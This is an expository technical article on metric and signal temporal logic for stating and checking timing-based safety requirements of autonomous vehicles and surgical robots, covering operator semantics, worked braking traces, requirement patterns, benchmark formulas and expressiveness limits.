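# Metric temporal logic for stating and checking safety requirements of autonomous vehicles and surgical robots

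## Why safety requirements need a logic with a clock

Metric temporal logic (MTL) is a formal language for requirements that contain deadlines and durations, such as "If the gap to the car ahead falls below 10 metres, braking starts within half a second." Written as an MTL formula, this requirement has exactly one meaning, and a program can check it against the recording of a drive. Researchers and engineers use MTL and the closely related signal temporal logic (STL) to specify what autonomous cars, surgical robots and other safety-critical machines must do, and then to check by testing, monitoring or proof that the machines comply.

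Cars and surgical robots are cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls a physical process. A brake command that arrives a second late may be useless, whereas in much ordinary software a late answer is still correct. The introduction to *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), a proposal for extending STL, accordingly treats timing as equal in importance to functional correctness. Computer scientists tend to reserve the word "safety" for requirements that nothing bad ever happens, but *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) notes that safety-critical requirements in industry also include strict deadlines, stability and the absence of oscillation.

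### Signals, traces and predicates

A signal is a quantity that varies over time. For a car following another on a motorway, the signals of interest are its speed, the gap between the two cars and whether the brakes are on. *Run-time Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, which Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues presented at a workshop in November 2024, describes a project based at Utrecht University. The project aims to build a program that follows a robot-assisted removal of the oesophagus and warns the surgeon when, for instance, a tool comes too close to the aorta. The signals here are the positions and speeds of the robot's tools and the angles of its grippers.

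Mathematically, a signal has a value at every instant, but sensors and simulators deliver only samples of it. The recorded or simulated signals of one run make up a trace. In the Utrecht project, each sensor reading has a time stamp and becomes one state of the trace.

A predicate is a basic statement about signals that is true or false at any instant, such as "the gap is below 10 metres" or "the distance to the aorta is greater than d". Evaluating it over time turns numerical signals into a record of when the statement is true and when it is false, and temporal logic works on such records. The choice of d remains a medical question, since a surgeon may have good reason to work very close to the aorta.

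### Order without a clock

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) laid the foundation of linear temporal logic (LTL), from which MTL and STL descend. Classical work on program correctness dealt with programs that compute a result and stop, but an operating system should never stop, and its users want every request to get a response eventually. To express this requirement, Pnueli borrowed two operators from tense logic, a branch of philosophical logic: G for "always" and F for "eventually". With an arrow for "implies", the requirement is written G (request → F response).

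Pnueli's two operators could not express every kind of fairness between competing requests, and in 1980 *On the temporal analysis of fairness* added a third, "until". Today's LTL also has "next", which refers to the following state of the trace. The examples for "always" and "until" below come from the Utrecht project.

| Operator | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always | G (distance to aorta > d): the tool stays more than d away from the aorta in every state |
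| F p | eventually | F (car at destination): the car arrives at some point |
| p U q | until | (needle advances along the wound) U (knot tied): the stitching keeps its direction until the surgeon ties the knot |
| X p | next | X (brakes on): the brakes are on in the following state |

Pnueli deliberately left the clock out of his temporal logic. Earlier work had attached an explicit time variable to every event, and he thought this was so powerful that it might hide which properties of time a proof needs. He considered questions such as whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds to be a separate domain, and did not address them. He said his framework could cover programs that control robots, provided that their evolution in time was discrete.

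For a car, the missing clock matters at once. The request-and-response pattern gives

G (gap < 10 → F braking)

and a car that brakes a full minute after the gap has closed satisfies this formula. So does a car that brakes only after the collision. As Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, observe, nothing limits the distance between the trigger and the response. Nor can a finite recording settle that the car has broken the rule, because the braking might have come just after the recording ended. Monitoring tools can get round this by convention and count an "eventually" as false if it is still unfulfilled when the trace ends, but then the verdict depends on when somebody switched the recorder off. With a limit of half a second, the trace settles the matter half a second after the gap closes.

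### Counting steps instead of seconds

LTL does offer a substitute for a deadline, which is to count states. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a requirement that q must follow p after two or three steps:

G (p → (X X q ∨ X X X q))

where ∨ means "or". They add that this becomes cumbersome for long delays. The Utrecht project gives an idea of how cumbersome.

Gogoladze and colleagues drew up their list of requirements with medical experts, and one entry is "stopping for more than X seconds". A surgeon who stops for longer than a few seconds may have run into trouble. To express this in a version of LTL for finite traces, they replaced the seconds by a number of steps, m. Each state of their trace also stores the previous coordinates of the tool tip, so that a predicate can test whether x, y or z has changed. If "still" stands for the case in which none of the three has changed, their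 formula amounts to

G ¬(still ∧ X (still ∧ X (still ∧ … )))

with m − 1 "next" operators, one inside the other. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the formula forbids m still states in a row. In the original the chain appears three times, once for each coordinate.

Suppose the sensors deliver 100 readings a second and the limit is three seconds. Then m is 300, and the full formula contains 897 "next" operators. A program can generate a formula that long. The worse problem is that the surgeons' limit no longer appears in it, only the product of that limit and the sampling rate. At 1,000 readings a second, the same formula would forbid a pause of 0.3 seconds, and on video at 30 frames a second it would allow pauses of almost ten seconds. Equipment does change in practice. Gogoladze (2025) switched to the video image that the surgeon sees because the research robot in the Utrecht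 project runs only on hardware that hospitals no longer use. Even within one operation, lost or irregular readings change how long m steps last.

Some traces have no regular time steps to count. The tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) mainly builds traces for LTL by adding a new state only when a basic statement changes between true and false. A robot that spends a second in the kitchen then produces the same sequence as one that spends an hour there. Similarly, a three-second pause of a surgical tool would look the same as a three-minute pause if nothing else changed, and no number of nested "next" operators could distinguish them.

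In MTL the requirement takes one line:

G F_[0,3] (tool speed ≥ ε)

The subscript [0,3] is a time window in seconds, starting at the moment under consideration. At every moment of the operation, the tool must reach a speed of at least ε within the next three seconds, so a longer pause breaks the rule. Speeds below the small threshold ε count as standing still. This tolerates noise better than a test for identical coordinates, because noisy measurements seldom repeat exactly. That advantage doesn't depend on the clock, since an LTL formula could use the same predicate.

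LTL can express the surgeons' rule on a trace with a fixed sampling rate. Bartocci and colleagues accept that in discrete time the window is only "syntactic sugar", a shorter way to write the chain of steps. MTL's advantages there are brevity and the right unit. In continuous time, there is always another instant between any two, so X has no next instant to refer to and only the window still makes sense.

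### From MTL to STL

Koymans introduced MTL in 1990 as a specification language for real-time systems, the kind of computer system whose correctness depends on deadlines. He added a measure of the distance between moments to the models of temporal logic and attached time limits to the operators. Sogokon and colleagues explain why cyber-physical systems called for such a step: LTL deals with discrete states and discrete time, so it applies to a moving machine only after someone has cut the motion into discrete pieces. With time windows, a typical robot task becomes

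F_[0,T] target ∧ G_[0,T] safe

which means that the robot reaches its target within T time units and stays in safe states throughout.

MTL permits single-point time windows, such as "exactly five seconds later". In 1996 Alur et al. described a restricted version, metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which forbids such windows so that an algorithm can decide whether any behaviour could satisfy a given formula. Maler and Nickovic built on MITL when they introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004. In MTL the basic statements are propositions such as "braking", and something outside the logic has to determine when they are true. STL formulas can compare a signal with a threshold directly.

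The early case studies had to do with chips, not cars. Simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex analog circuit can take hours or even days, according to Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a later overview, and engineers often examined the resulting curves with scripts that they wrote by hand for one purpose and could not reuse. The two authors wanted to replace the scripts with formulas. Their introductory example concerns a signal x that must always stay between −6 and 6. In addition, whenever a trigger switches on, x must come within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and then remain there for at least 300:

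G (|x| < 6 ∧ (trigger rises → F_[0,600] G_[0,300] |x| < 1))

The same formula, with suitable numbers, becomes a driving requirement if x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane and the trigger marks the end of an evasive manoeuvre. Nothing in the formula depends on electronics, which helps explain how STL could spread to robotics, control engineering and biomedicine.

The two logics are so closely related that their names are sometimes used interchangeably. Bartocci and colleagues define STL as continuous-time MTL with numerical predicates. Tumova and colleagues describe MTL as LTL with time intervals, or as STL with propositions in place of threshold predicates. Replacing the comparison "gap < 10" with a proposition p turns an STL formula into an MTL formula without changing its temporal part. Papers that use the name MTL when discussing speeds and distances are therefore seldom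 wrong in substance. But the replacement discards information, because p is false whether the gap is 11 metres or 110. Measuring how narrowly a car kept to the rule requires the gap itself.

### Testing, monitoring and proof

The assurance a satisfied formula gives depends on how much behaviour has been checked against it. In testing, a simulator runs many drives or operations, and a program checks the trace of each. A trace that violates the formula is a counterexample, which engineers can replay and study. Even if testing finds no counterexample, there may still be a fault in a situation that nobody simulated. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Maler and Ničković likewise concede that their method catches faults but does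 not guarantee correctness.

Monitoring checks a single trace as the system runs, so that a person or a supervising controller can still step in. How early a monitor can warn them depends on the form of the requirement. It can report that a tool is too close to the aorta as soon as the distance falls to the limit, but for some other requirements it has to wait. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) describes hospital robots that check a patient's scheduled care against STL formulas. One formula requires the expected effect of a medicine to appear between a minimum and a maximum delay after the patient takes it. If the effect fails to appear, the monitor cannot confirm the violation until the maximum delay has passed.

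A proof covers every behaviour of a mathematical model, including those that no one thought of simulating. Bartocci and colleagues argue that practically exact models exist for some programs and digital circuits, but not for cyber-physical systems, which are machines that interact with the physical world. They call complete verification of these systems "impossible, if not meaningless". Even so, when Azaiez and colleagues reviewed 181 papers on formal methods for autonomous robots, they found that 130 used model checking, an automatic search through all the states of a model, while 24 monitored running systems and 18 used theorem proving. (They did not search for simulation-based testing as such, so the counts don't show how common it is.) Temporal logic was the most common language for the requirements, used in 90 papers.

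The contradiction mostly disappears when we consider the models these papers used. Of the papers, 117 modelled the robot as a system of discrete states and transitions, and only 12 described it with differential equations. Model checking can cover a discrete system completely, but the result applies to the robot only as far as the robot behaves like the model. Sogokon and colleagues make the same point about a project that checked an unmanned aircraft's control system against three passages from the Rules of the Air. They argue that if the model does not faithfully represent the aircraft, the check establishes nothing about how the aircraft will fly.

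## How a formula states deadlines, durations and order

Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell (2018), in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, put the whole grammar of MTL on one line:

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U_I φ | φ S_I φ

The Greek letter φ stands for any formula, and the vertical bars separate the ways of making one. A formula is the constant "true", a proposition p such as "braking", the negation of a formula, or two formulas joined by "and", "until" or "since", which refers to the past. The subscript I is a time window. STL replaces p with a comparison between signals and a threshold. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) write this comparison as f(Y) > c in *RTAMT*, which describes a software library that generates monitors from STL formulas. The function f may combine several signals, so the comparison can also test a computed quantity, such as the gap divided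 by the closing speed.

The rules build formulas from other formulas, so formulas can nest. "Braking" is a formula, so F_[0,0.5] braking is one too, and so is G (gap < 10 → F_[0,0.5] braking). Here φ → ψ is short for ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ), which is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. An implication is therefore true whenever its left side is false, so this rule about short gaps holds trivially while the gap is 10 or more.

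### When until, eventually and always are true

A formula is true or false at each time t of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at time 0. The conditions for the three main temporal operators are as follows.

| Formula | True at time t exactly when | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| φ U_[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ is true at every time from t up to, but not including, t′ | "φ holds until ψ does, and ψ comes between a and b seconds from now" |
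| F_[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time between t + a and t + b | "φ holds at least once between a and b seconds from now" |
| G_[a,b] φ | φ is true at every time between t + a and t + b | "φ holds throughout, from a to b seconds from now" |

Of the three operators, the grammar includes only "until", because the other two can be defined from it. F_I φ is short for true U_I φ. The left side always holds, so the formula requires only that φ be true at some moment in the window. G_I φ is short for ¬F_I ¬φ, which means that φ is never false in the window. If an operator has no subscript, its window runs from now to the end of time.

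Because the windows are measured from t, nested operators express relative deadlines. In the braking rule, G covers every moment of the drive, and a new half-second window for F starts at each one.

Authors differ on whether the present moment counts. It does under the conditions in the table, so a car that is braking at the instant the gap closes has met its deadline, even if it releases the brake straight away. Ho and colleagues use a strict "until" that concerns only later moments, so the same car would have to brake again. The strict version has the advantage that it can define "next". The formula false U φ requires "false" to hold at every moment strictly between now and the moment when φ is true. Since "false" never holds, there must be no moments in between, and φ has to be true at the next sample.

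A larger difference concerns windows that start later than now. Take a car that has to stop on the hard shoulder:

(hazard lights on) U_[5,10] (car stationary)

According to the table, the lights must be on from now until the car stops, which must happen between 5 and 10 seconds from now. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) replaces this operator with one whose left side must hold only from the start of the window. A driver who switches the lights on after four seconds would then comply, but would violate the rule under the usual definition. The paper also calls the new operator "until", so it is worth checking the definition before reusing a formula from another paper.

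### A braking manoeuvre checked by hand

Suppose a car records its gap d to the car ahead and its own deceleration b every half second for three seconds. The requirement is that whenever the gap is below 10 metres during the first two seconds, the deceleration reaches at least 4 m/s² within one second:

G_[0,2] (d < 10 → F_[0,1] b ≥ 4)

Evaluation runs from the inside out. The two predicates come first, then the "eventually", then the implication and finally the "always".

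| t (s) | d (m) | b (m/s²) | d < 10? | b ≥ 4 within 1 s? | b ≥ 4 within 0.5 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | yes | yes, at 2 s | no |
| 1.5 | 8 | 3 | yes | yes, at 2 s | yes, at 2 s |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | yes | yes, at 2 s | yes, at 2 s |
| 2.5 | 11 | 5 | | | |
| 3 | 13 | 2 | | | |

At 0 and 0.5 seconds the gap is long enough, so the implication is true even though no hard braking follows within a second. At 1 second the gap is 9 metres. The decelerations in the window from 1 to 2 seconds are 1, 3 and 5, and the last is enough to make the implication true. It is also true at 1.5 and 2 seconds, so it holds at all five moments from 0 to 2 seconds and the trace satisfies the formula.

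With a deadline of half a second, the formula becomes

G_[0,2] (d < 10 → F_[0,0.5] b ≥ 4)

and the window that opens at 1 second contains only the decelerations 1 and 3. The implication is false there. It is true at the four other moments, but one exception is enough to make an "always" false, so the trace violates the formula. (By how much it falls short is a question for the robustness measures of a later section.)

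### Samples and continuous time

The check above used only the seven sampled moments. Ho and colleagues call this the pointwise semantics of MTL and contrast it with a continuous semantics, which covers every instant. The braking example shows how the choice of semantics can change whether a formula holds.

With a deadline of 0.95 seconds, the sampled trace violates the formula, because the window opens at 1 second and closes at 1.95, just before the sample with sufficient deceleration. If straight lines join the samples, the trace satisfies the formula. The gap falls from 12 to 9 metres between 0.5 and 1 second, passing 10 metres at about 0.83 seconds. The deceleration rises from 3 to 5 between 1.5 and 2 seconds, passing 4 at 1.75 seconds, about 0.92 seconds after the gap passed 10 metres.

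In their continuous-time mode, Yamaguchi and colleagues assume that a signal keeps its value until the next sample, rather than following a straight line between samples. The gap then drops below 10 metres at 1 second and the deceleration reaches 5 at 2 seconds, so the car misses the 0.95-second deadline after all. We can't tell which verdict is correct, because the recording doesn't show what the gap and deceleration did between samples.

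A window can also fall entirely between two samples. *Querying Log Data with Metric Temporal Logic (Technical Report)* (2017) points out that the formula "false is true exactly one time unit from now" is satisfiable in the pointwise semantics. If the trace has no entries in the window, an "always" formula over it is true because there is nothing to check. In a log with one entry per second, G_[0.4,0.6] (force ≤ f_max) is therefore true however much force a surgical robot applies, and F_[0.4,0.6] braking is false even if a car brakes continuously. The report describes the continuous semantics as the natural choice for modelling time.

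Nested operators add a less obvious problem. The formula F F_[1,1] cut is true if there is a moment exactly one second before a cut. If the surgeon cuts at 2.5 seconds, the formula is true in the continuous semantics because 1.5 seconds is such a moment. The pointwise semantics considers only moments with log entries, so if the log records only events and nothing happened at 1.5 seconds, the formula is false. Ho and colleagues use a formula of this shape to illustrate the difference.

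Digital hardware also alters a signal's values. In *Quantitative monitoring of STL with edit distance*, Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues (2018) evaluate formulas on signals that a converter has sampled and then rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of one metre, a gap of 9.6 metres becomes 10, so the predicate "gap < 10" is false although the real gap is too short.

### How much of the future a verdict needs

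The braking formula with the one-second deadline covers the moments from 0 to 2 seconds, but checking it required samples up to 3 seconds. The horizon of a formula is the length of future signal that may affect its truth value. Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, gives rules for computing it from the formula alone. A predicate has horizon 0 because its truth depends only on present values. Negation does not change the horizon, and a formula with "and" or "or" takes the larger horizon of its two parts. For G_[a,b] φ and F_[a,b] φ, the horizon is b plus that of φ, because φ may need to be evaluated up to b seconds ahead and its truth there may depend on later values. Renganathan does not cover "until", but Yamaguchi and colleagues assign it b plus the larger horizon of its two sides.

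The braking formula has a horizon of 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 seconds, exactly the length of the recording. The windows in F_[0,600] G_[0,300] |x| < 1, the core of the chip requirement from Maler and Ničković's introductory example, add up to 900 time units. An "always" without a subscript has an infinite horizon. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, Maler and Ničković (2004) avoided this problem by restricting the original STL to a bounded subset of MITL.

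If a recording is shorter than the horizon, the evaluator needs a convention for the cases it leaves undecided. Suppose the car's recorder had stopped at 1.5 seconds. The gap fell below 10 metres at 1 second, the deceleration has reached 3, and half a second of the deadline is left. Under the definition of Yamaguchi and colleagues, the unfulfilled "eventually" is false, so the car has broken the rule. Frehse, Kekatos and colleagues, in *A Toolchain for Verifying Safety Properties of Hybrid Automata via Pattern Templates*, take what they call an optimistic view. For a deadline of T, they do not check triggers in the last T time units of a run, because the run might have gone on to meet the requirement. Under this convention, the car passes. Neither convention is wrong, but a count of violations means little unless the test report states which one was used. A simulation can avoid the problem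 by running for at least the length of the horizon.

### Looking back instead of ahead

The operator S in the grammar, "since", mirrors "until". φ S_[a,b] ψ is true at time t if ψ was true at some time between b and a seconds ago and φ has been true at every moment after that, up to and including t. It yields two simpler operators in the same way as "until" does:

- O_[a,b] φ, "once": φ was true at least once between b and a seconds ago.
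- H_[a,b] φ, "historically": φ was true throughout the period from b to a seconds ago.

Ho and colleagues cite a proof by Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey that MTL with past operators can express properties that MTL with future operators alone cannot.

For monitoring, the attraction is practical. The truth of a past formula depends only on signals that have already arrived. A monitor can therefore give its verdict at once, without storing samples while it waits for later ones, as *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) explains. Some requirements refer to the past anyway. *A Formal Approach For Modelling And Analysing Surgical Procedures (Extended Version)* (2024) uses a linear temporal logic that can state that if one event occurs now, others must have occurred before it. Its example is that a surgeon should only cut after applying clips, so that the patient doesn't bleed.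 In the notation used here:

G (cut → O clipped)

At the moment of the cut, everything needed for the verdict is on record.

A formula about the future can also become one about the past, provided its horizon is finite. Yamaguchi and colleagues do this automatically, in a step called pastification. The idea is to wait until the horizon has passed and then ask the same question looking back. For the braking rule with a deadline of one second, the part inside the "always" turns into

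O_[1,1] (d < 10) → O_[0,1] (b ≥ 4)

or, in words, "if the gap was below 10 metres exactly one second ago, the deceleration has reached 4 m/s² at some point since then". With the half-second deadline, the translated formula is O_[0.5,0.5] (d < 10) → O_[0,0.5] (b ≥ 4). On the trace above it becomes false at 1.5 seconds, so a monitor would report the violation then and not at 1 second, when the gap was first too short. The translation spares the monitor any dealings with the future, but it cannot make the verdict come earlier.

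The formula also relies on a sample from exactly one second earlier. Jakšić and colleagues allow single-point windows such as [1,1] because time in their signals advances in whole steps. If samples come at irregular times and none is exactly one second old, O_[1,1] (d < 10) is false in the pointwise semantics, so the implication is true and the monitor does not report a dangerously short gap.

### A small pattern book

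Most requirements in practice follow a few recurring patterns. Hoxha (2017), in *Formal Requirements-Driven Analysis of Cyber Physical Systems*, sorts MTL formulas into classes such as safety, stabilisation and recurrence. Frehse and colleagues use templates from an existing catalogue, such as "minimum duration" and "bounded response", and illustrate them with anti-lock brakes and an engine starter. The table gives a driving and a surgical formula for each of six patterns. Times are in seconds, and an arrow before a proposition marks the sample at which it becomes true (↑) or false (↓).

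| Pattern | Driving | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | G_[0,20] (speed < 120) | G_[0,30] (¬puncturing → force ≤ f_max) |
| Bounded response | G (gap < 10 → F_[0,0.5] braking) | G (force > f_max → F_[0,0.2] tool retracting) |
| Minimum dwell time | G (↓cranking → G_[0,120] ¬cranking) | G (↑clamp closed → G_[0,5] clamp closed) |
| Settling | G (↑new set speed → F_[0,8] G_[0,5] speed within 2 km/h of set speed) | G (↑new target → F_[0,1] G_[0,0.5] tool tip within 0.5 mm of target) |
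| Precedence | G (crossing lane line → O_[1,5] indicator on) | G (cut → O clipped) |
| Ordered sequence | (¬pass U pull out) ∧ (¬move back U pass) | (¬aligned U tissue tested) ∧ (¬puncture U aligned) |

The surgical invariant comes from Hoxha and applies to a robot arm that punctures tissue with a needle. It requires the force on the patient to stay below a limit during a 30-second operation, except while the needle goes in. The cranking rule restates a requirement from Frehse and colleagues that an engine starter stay off for at least 120 seconds before it cranks again. Several other entries use invented numbers to show the form.

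Frehse and colleagues require a bounded response to last for some nonzero time, because their checking method could otherwise raise a false alarm. Their catalogue also contains an upper limit on durations, such as the rule that the starter may crank for no longer than 10 seconds. In MTL this is essentially G F_[0,10] ¬cranking, the same form as the rule against long pauses in surgery. The requirement that anti-lock brakes check for skidding every 10 milliseconds, G F_[0,0.01] check, also has this form.

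The arrows in the dwell-time formulas are easy to overlook and essential. Suppose an engineer leaves one out and writes

G (clamp closed → G_[0,5] clamp closed)

Under this formula, the surgeon could never reopen a closed clamp, although it seems to require only that the clamp stay closed for five seconds. The "always" applies the rule at every moment, so at the end of those five seconds, when the clamp is still closed, it must stay closed for another five. Frehse and colleagues warn of the same effect in their "bounded invariance" template if the trigger and consequence are the same predicate, which must then hold forever once it becomes true. To avoid this, the trigger must be the change from open to closed rather than the closed state.

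Precedence formulas can fail in the opposite direction, by permitting too much. "Once" never expires, so under G (cut → O clipped) a single clip at the start of the operation licenses every later cut, including one after the clip has slipped off. "Since" repairs this:

G (cut → (¬clip slipped) S clipped)

The formula would need separate propositions for each vessel so that it ties each cut to the right one. A version with "until", ¬cut U clipped, differs because "until" requires its right side to come true eventually. A surgeon who abandons the operation without clipping or cutting anything therefore violates it.

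The sequence formulas follow a template from Tumova and colleagues. The surgical one reflects the order of steps in Hoxha's puncturing task, where the robot tests the tissue, brings the needle to a perpendicular position and then punctures. It requires the test and the alignment but not the puncture, since ¬puncture U aligned is satisfied if the needle is aligned and the robot then stops. If the puncture is mandatory, the formula also needs F puncture. The needle may also be perpendicular for an instant before the test, while the arm is still travelling, and the trace then violates the formula although nothing went wrong. A proposition for the completed alignment step would avoid that.

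To attach deadlines to a sequence, one can nest the operators:

F_[0,10] (pull out ∧ F_[0,20] (pass ∧ F_[0,5] move back))

The driver must pull out within 10 seconds, pass the slower car within 20 seconds after that and move back within another 5 seconds. This version requires every step but does not prohibit other moves in between. A driver who moves back too early, pulls out again and completes the manoeuvre in time satisfies the formula, because it requires only that a suitable series of moments exist.

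### Two benchmark formulas, symbol by symbol

The patterns look less tidy in formulas that people use to test software. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list the requirements for a yearly competition between falsification tools. The requirement AT5 concerns a simulated car with an automatic transmission and comes in four copies, one per gear. For first gear it reads

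G_[0,30] ((¬g1 ∧ ○g1) → ○G_[0,2.5] g1)

where ○φ stands for F_[0.001,0.1] φ.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G_[0,30] | at every moment of the first 30 seconds: |
| ¬g1 | if the car is not in first gear now |
| ∧ ○g1 | and is in first gear at some moment between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds from now, |
| → ○ | then between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds from now there is a moment |
| G_[0,2.5] g1 | from which the car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds |

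This is a minimum dwell time, and ¬g1 ∧ ○g1 marks the shift into first gear, as the arrow ↑ does. Hoxha states the rule in plain English as well. After a shift into first gear, there should be no shift from it to any other gear within 2.5 seconds. His MTL formula uses the real "next" operator, G ((¬g1 ∧ X g1) → G_(0,2.5] g1). The round bracket excludes the present moment, when the car is still in another gear.

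The competition's formula uses "eventually within 0.001 to 0.1 seconds" as a substitute for "next", which would tie the rule to the sampling rate. The lower limit of 0.001 seconds excludes the present moment. At the competition's sample step of 0.01 seconds, the upper limit admits the next ten samples instead of only one. This seems to weaken the rule, since the 2.5 seconds could begin up to 0.1 seconds after the present moment, and the gearbox might slip out of first gear and back in before then.

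The 2.5 seconds in first gear must start at the shift itself, because the outer "always" also applies the rule at earlier moments. Exactly 0.1 seconds before the shift, the window contains only one sample in first gear, and that sample is the shift. Except at the edges of the run, the imitation therefore imposes the same dwell time as a true "next" would. The formula's horizon is 30 + 0.1 + 2.5 = 32.6 seconds, and the competition prescribes a simulation of at least 33 seconds.

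The requirement NN belongs to a magnet that a neural network holds in mid-air. Ref is the position it should take, Pos the position it has:

G_[1,37] (|Pos − Ref| > α + β|Ref| → F_[0,2] G_[0,1] ¬(α + β|Ref| ≤ |Pos − Ref|))

The vertical bars denote absolute values, so |Pos − Ref| is the distance between the two positions, or the error. The tolerance is α + β|Ref|, which is 0.065 at a reference position of 2 when α = 0.005 and β = 0.03. The left side of the arrow is true when the error exceeds the tolerance. On the right, the negation of "the tolerance is at most the error" means that the error is smaller than the tolerance. The formula therefore requires that if the magnet is too far from its reference position at any moment from 1 to 37 seconds, it must get close enough within 2 seconds and then stay close enough for a full second. The upper time limits add up to 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 seconds,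 the length of the simulation.

NN is a weak settling requirement because the magnet has to stay within tolerance for only one second. With a constant reference position, the magnet could repeatedly spend two seconds outside the tolerance and one second inside, and it would satisfy NN despite being off target two thirds of the time. The settling-time template of Frehse and colleagues is much stricter because it forbids leaving the tolerance band once the settling time has passed. But that template assumes a constant reference, and in this benchmark the reference can jump every three seconds, which is just long enough for two seconds of settling and one second within tolerance.

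## What the language cannot say

The nested overtaking formula gives each step its own deadline. Other requirements set a single deadline for the whole sequence: "After a collision alarm, the surgical robot withdraws its tool and then locks its arm, all within two seconds of the alarm." The obvious MTL formulas for what must follow the alarm are all incorrect.

| Attempt | Flaw |
|---|---|
| F_[0,2] (withdraw ∧ F_[0,2] lock) | accepts a lock almost four seconds after the alarm |
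| F_[0,1] (withdraw ∧ F_[0,1] lock) | rejects a withdrawal at 1.5 seconds and a lock at 1.8, although both are in time |
| F_[0,2] withdraw ∧ F_[0,2] lock | accepts the two events in the wrong order |

In each of them, the clock for the second event either starts afresh at the first event or ignores it. Timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL) lets a formula start a stopwatch and read it later:

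G (alarm → x.F (withdraw ∧ F (lock ∧ x ≤ 2)))

The prefix x. starts a stopwatch x at the alarm, and x ≤ 2 requires that the stopwatch show at most 2 when the arm locks. Every MTL formula has a TPTL equivalent, because any time window can be written as a condition on a stopwatch. Alur and Henzinger conjectured in 1990 that some TPTL formulas have no MTL equivalent, and they proposed a formula of this shape as an example.

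Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey confirmed the conjecture for logics without past operators in *On the Expressiveness of TPTL and MTL* (2005), but the candidate formula proves it only for sampled events. On a log of time-stamped events, no MTL formula is equivalent to x.F (withdraw ∧ F (lock ∧ x ≤ 2)). The proof uses pairs of logs in which nothing happens until shortly before the two-second limit, when withdrawals and locks begin to alternate rapidly. Only one log in each pair has a withdrawal followed by a lock before the limit. Every MTL formula has a smallest time unit and a maximum nesting depth, and for each combination of the two there is a pair of logs whose events are too closely spaced for the formula to tell the logs apart.

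In continuous time, an MTL equivalent does exist. It joins three cases with "or":

- F_[0,1] withdraw ∧ F_[1,2] lock: the withdrawal comes in the first second and the lock in the second.
- F_[0,1] (withdraw ∧ F_[0,1] lock): the withdrawal comes in the first second and the lock at most a second later.
- F_[0,1] (F_[0,1] withdraw ∧ F_[1,1] lock): the withdrawal falls within the last second before the lock.

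The third case refers to the moment exactly one second before the lock, and a log of events may have no entry for that moment. In continuous time, MTL can also express longer sequences with a shared deadline, although Bouyer and colleagues' construction can make the formula exponentially longer.

To separate the two logics in continuous time, they needed a different formula. With driving commands as its events, it reads

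x.F (brake ∧ x ≤ 1 ∧ G (x ≤ 1 → ¬accelerate))

In continuous time, MTL without past operators cannot express the requirement that a car brake within the next second and not accelerate again before that second is over.

### What past operators and fractions add

The braking requirement becomes easy to state with "since". The formula F_[1,1] (¬accelerate S_[0,1] brake) holds if, at the end of the next second, the vehicle has braked during that second and has not accelerated since.

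For the alarm, looking back works less well. At the start of a log, F_[0,2] (lock ∧ O withdraw) means the same as the TPTL formula. In the middle of an operation it is weaker, because "once" also accepts a withdrawal from before the alarm. Pandya and Shah (2011), in *On Expressive Powers of Timed Logics*, proved that past operators do not always close the gap. On sampled events, MTL with whole-number windows cannot express that b and then c both follow a by more than one and less than two seconds. Fractional windows remove this particular obstacle, as follows from an equivalence theorem by Ho, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Equivalence Between Decidable Freeze and Metric Timed Temporal Logics*. The same paper also covers an operator that makes the detour unnecessary:

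G (alarm → Pn_[0,2] (withdraw, lock))

Pn, the Pnueli operator, requires its arguments to occur in the given order and all within the window.

A shared deadline is therefore impossible to state in future-only MTL on sampled events, and merely awkward once past operators and fractions are available. An engineer whose tool has neither TPTL nor the Pnueli operator can have another program record the time since the last alarm as an extra signal, τ:

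G (alarm → F_[0,2] (withdraw ∧ F_[0,2] (lock ∧ τ ≤ 2)))

This fails if alarms overlap. Suppose alarms sound at 0 and 1.5 seconds, the tool withdraws at 1.9 and the arm locks at 3.4. The second alarm resets τ, so τ is only 1.9 when the arm locks, and the trace passes even though the robot missed the first alarm's deadline by 1.4 seconds. TPTL avoids this by giving each alarm its own stopwatch.

In *Expressive Completeness for Metric Temporal Logic*, Hunter, Ouaknine and Worrell (2012) measured MTL against a first-order logic whose formulas can name moments and compare them, such as "There are two different moments within the next second at which the wheel slips." They proved that MTL can express everything about a given moment that this logic can, provided that time is continuous, both "until" and "since" are available, and windows may have fractional limits. TPTL lies between the two logics,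 so under these conditions it is no stronger than MTL. This doesn't contradict Bouyer and colleagues, who left open what happens when past operators are included.

MTL with whole-number time windows cannot express the wheel-slip requirement. MTL with half-second windows can, by splitting it into three cases: both slips in the first half of the second, both in the second half, or one in each. The translated formula can therefore need finer time limits than the original requirement. Hunter (2012) showed in *When is Metric Temporal Logic Expressively Complete?* that operators that count events are an alternative to fractional time limits.

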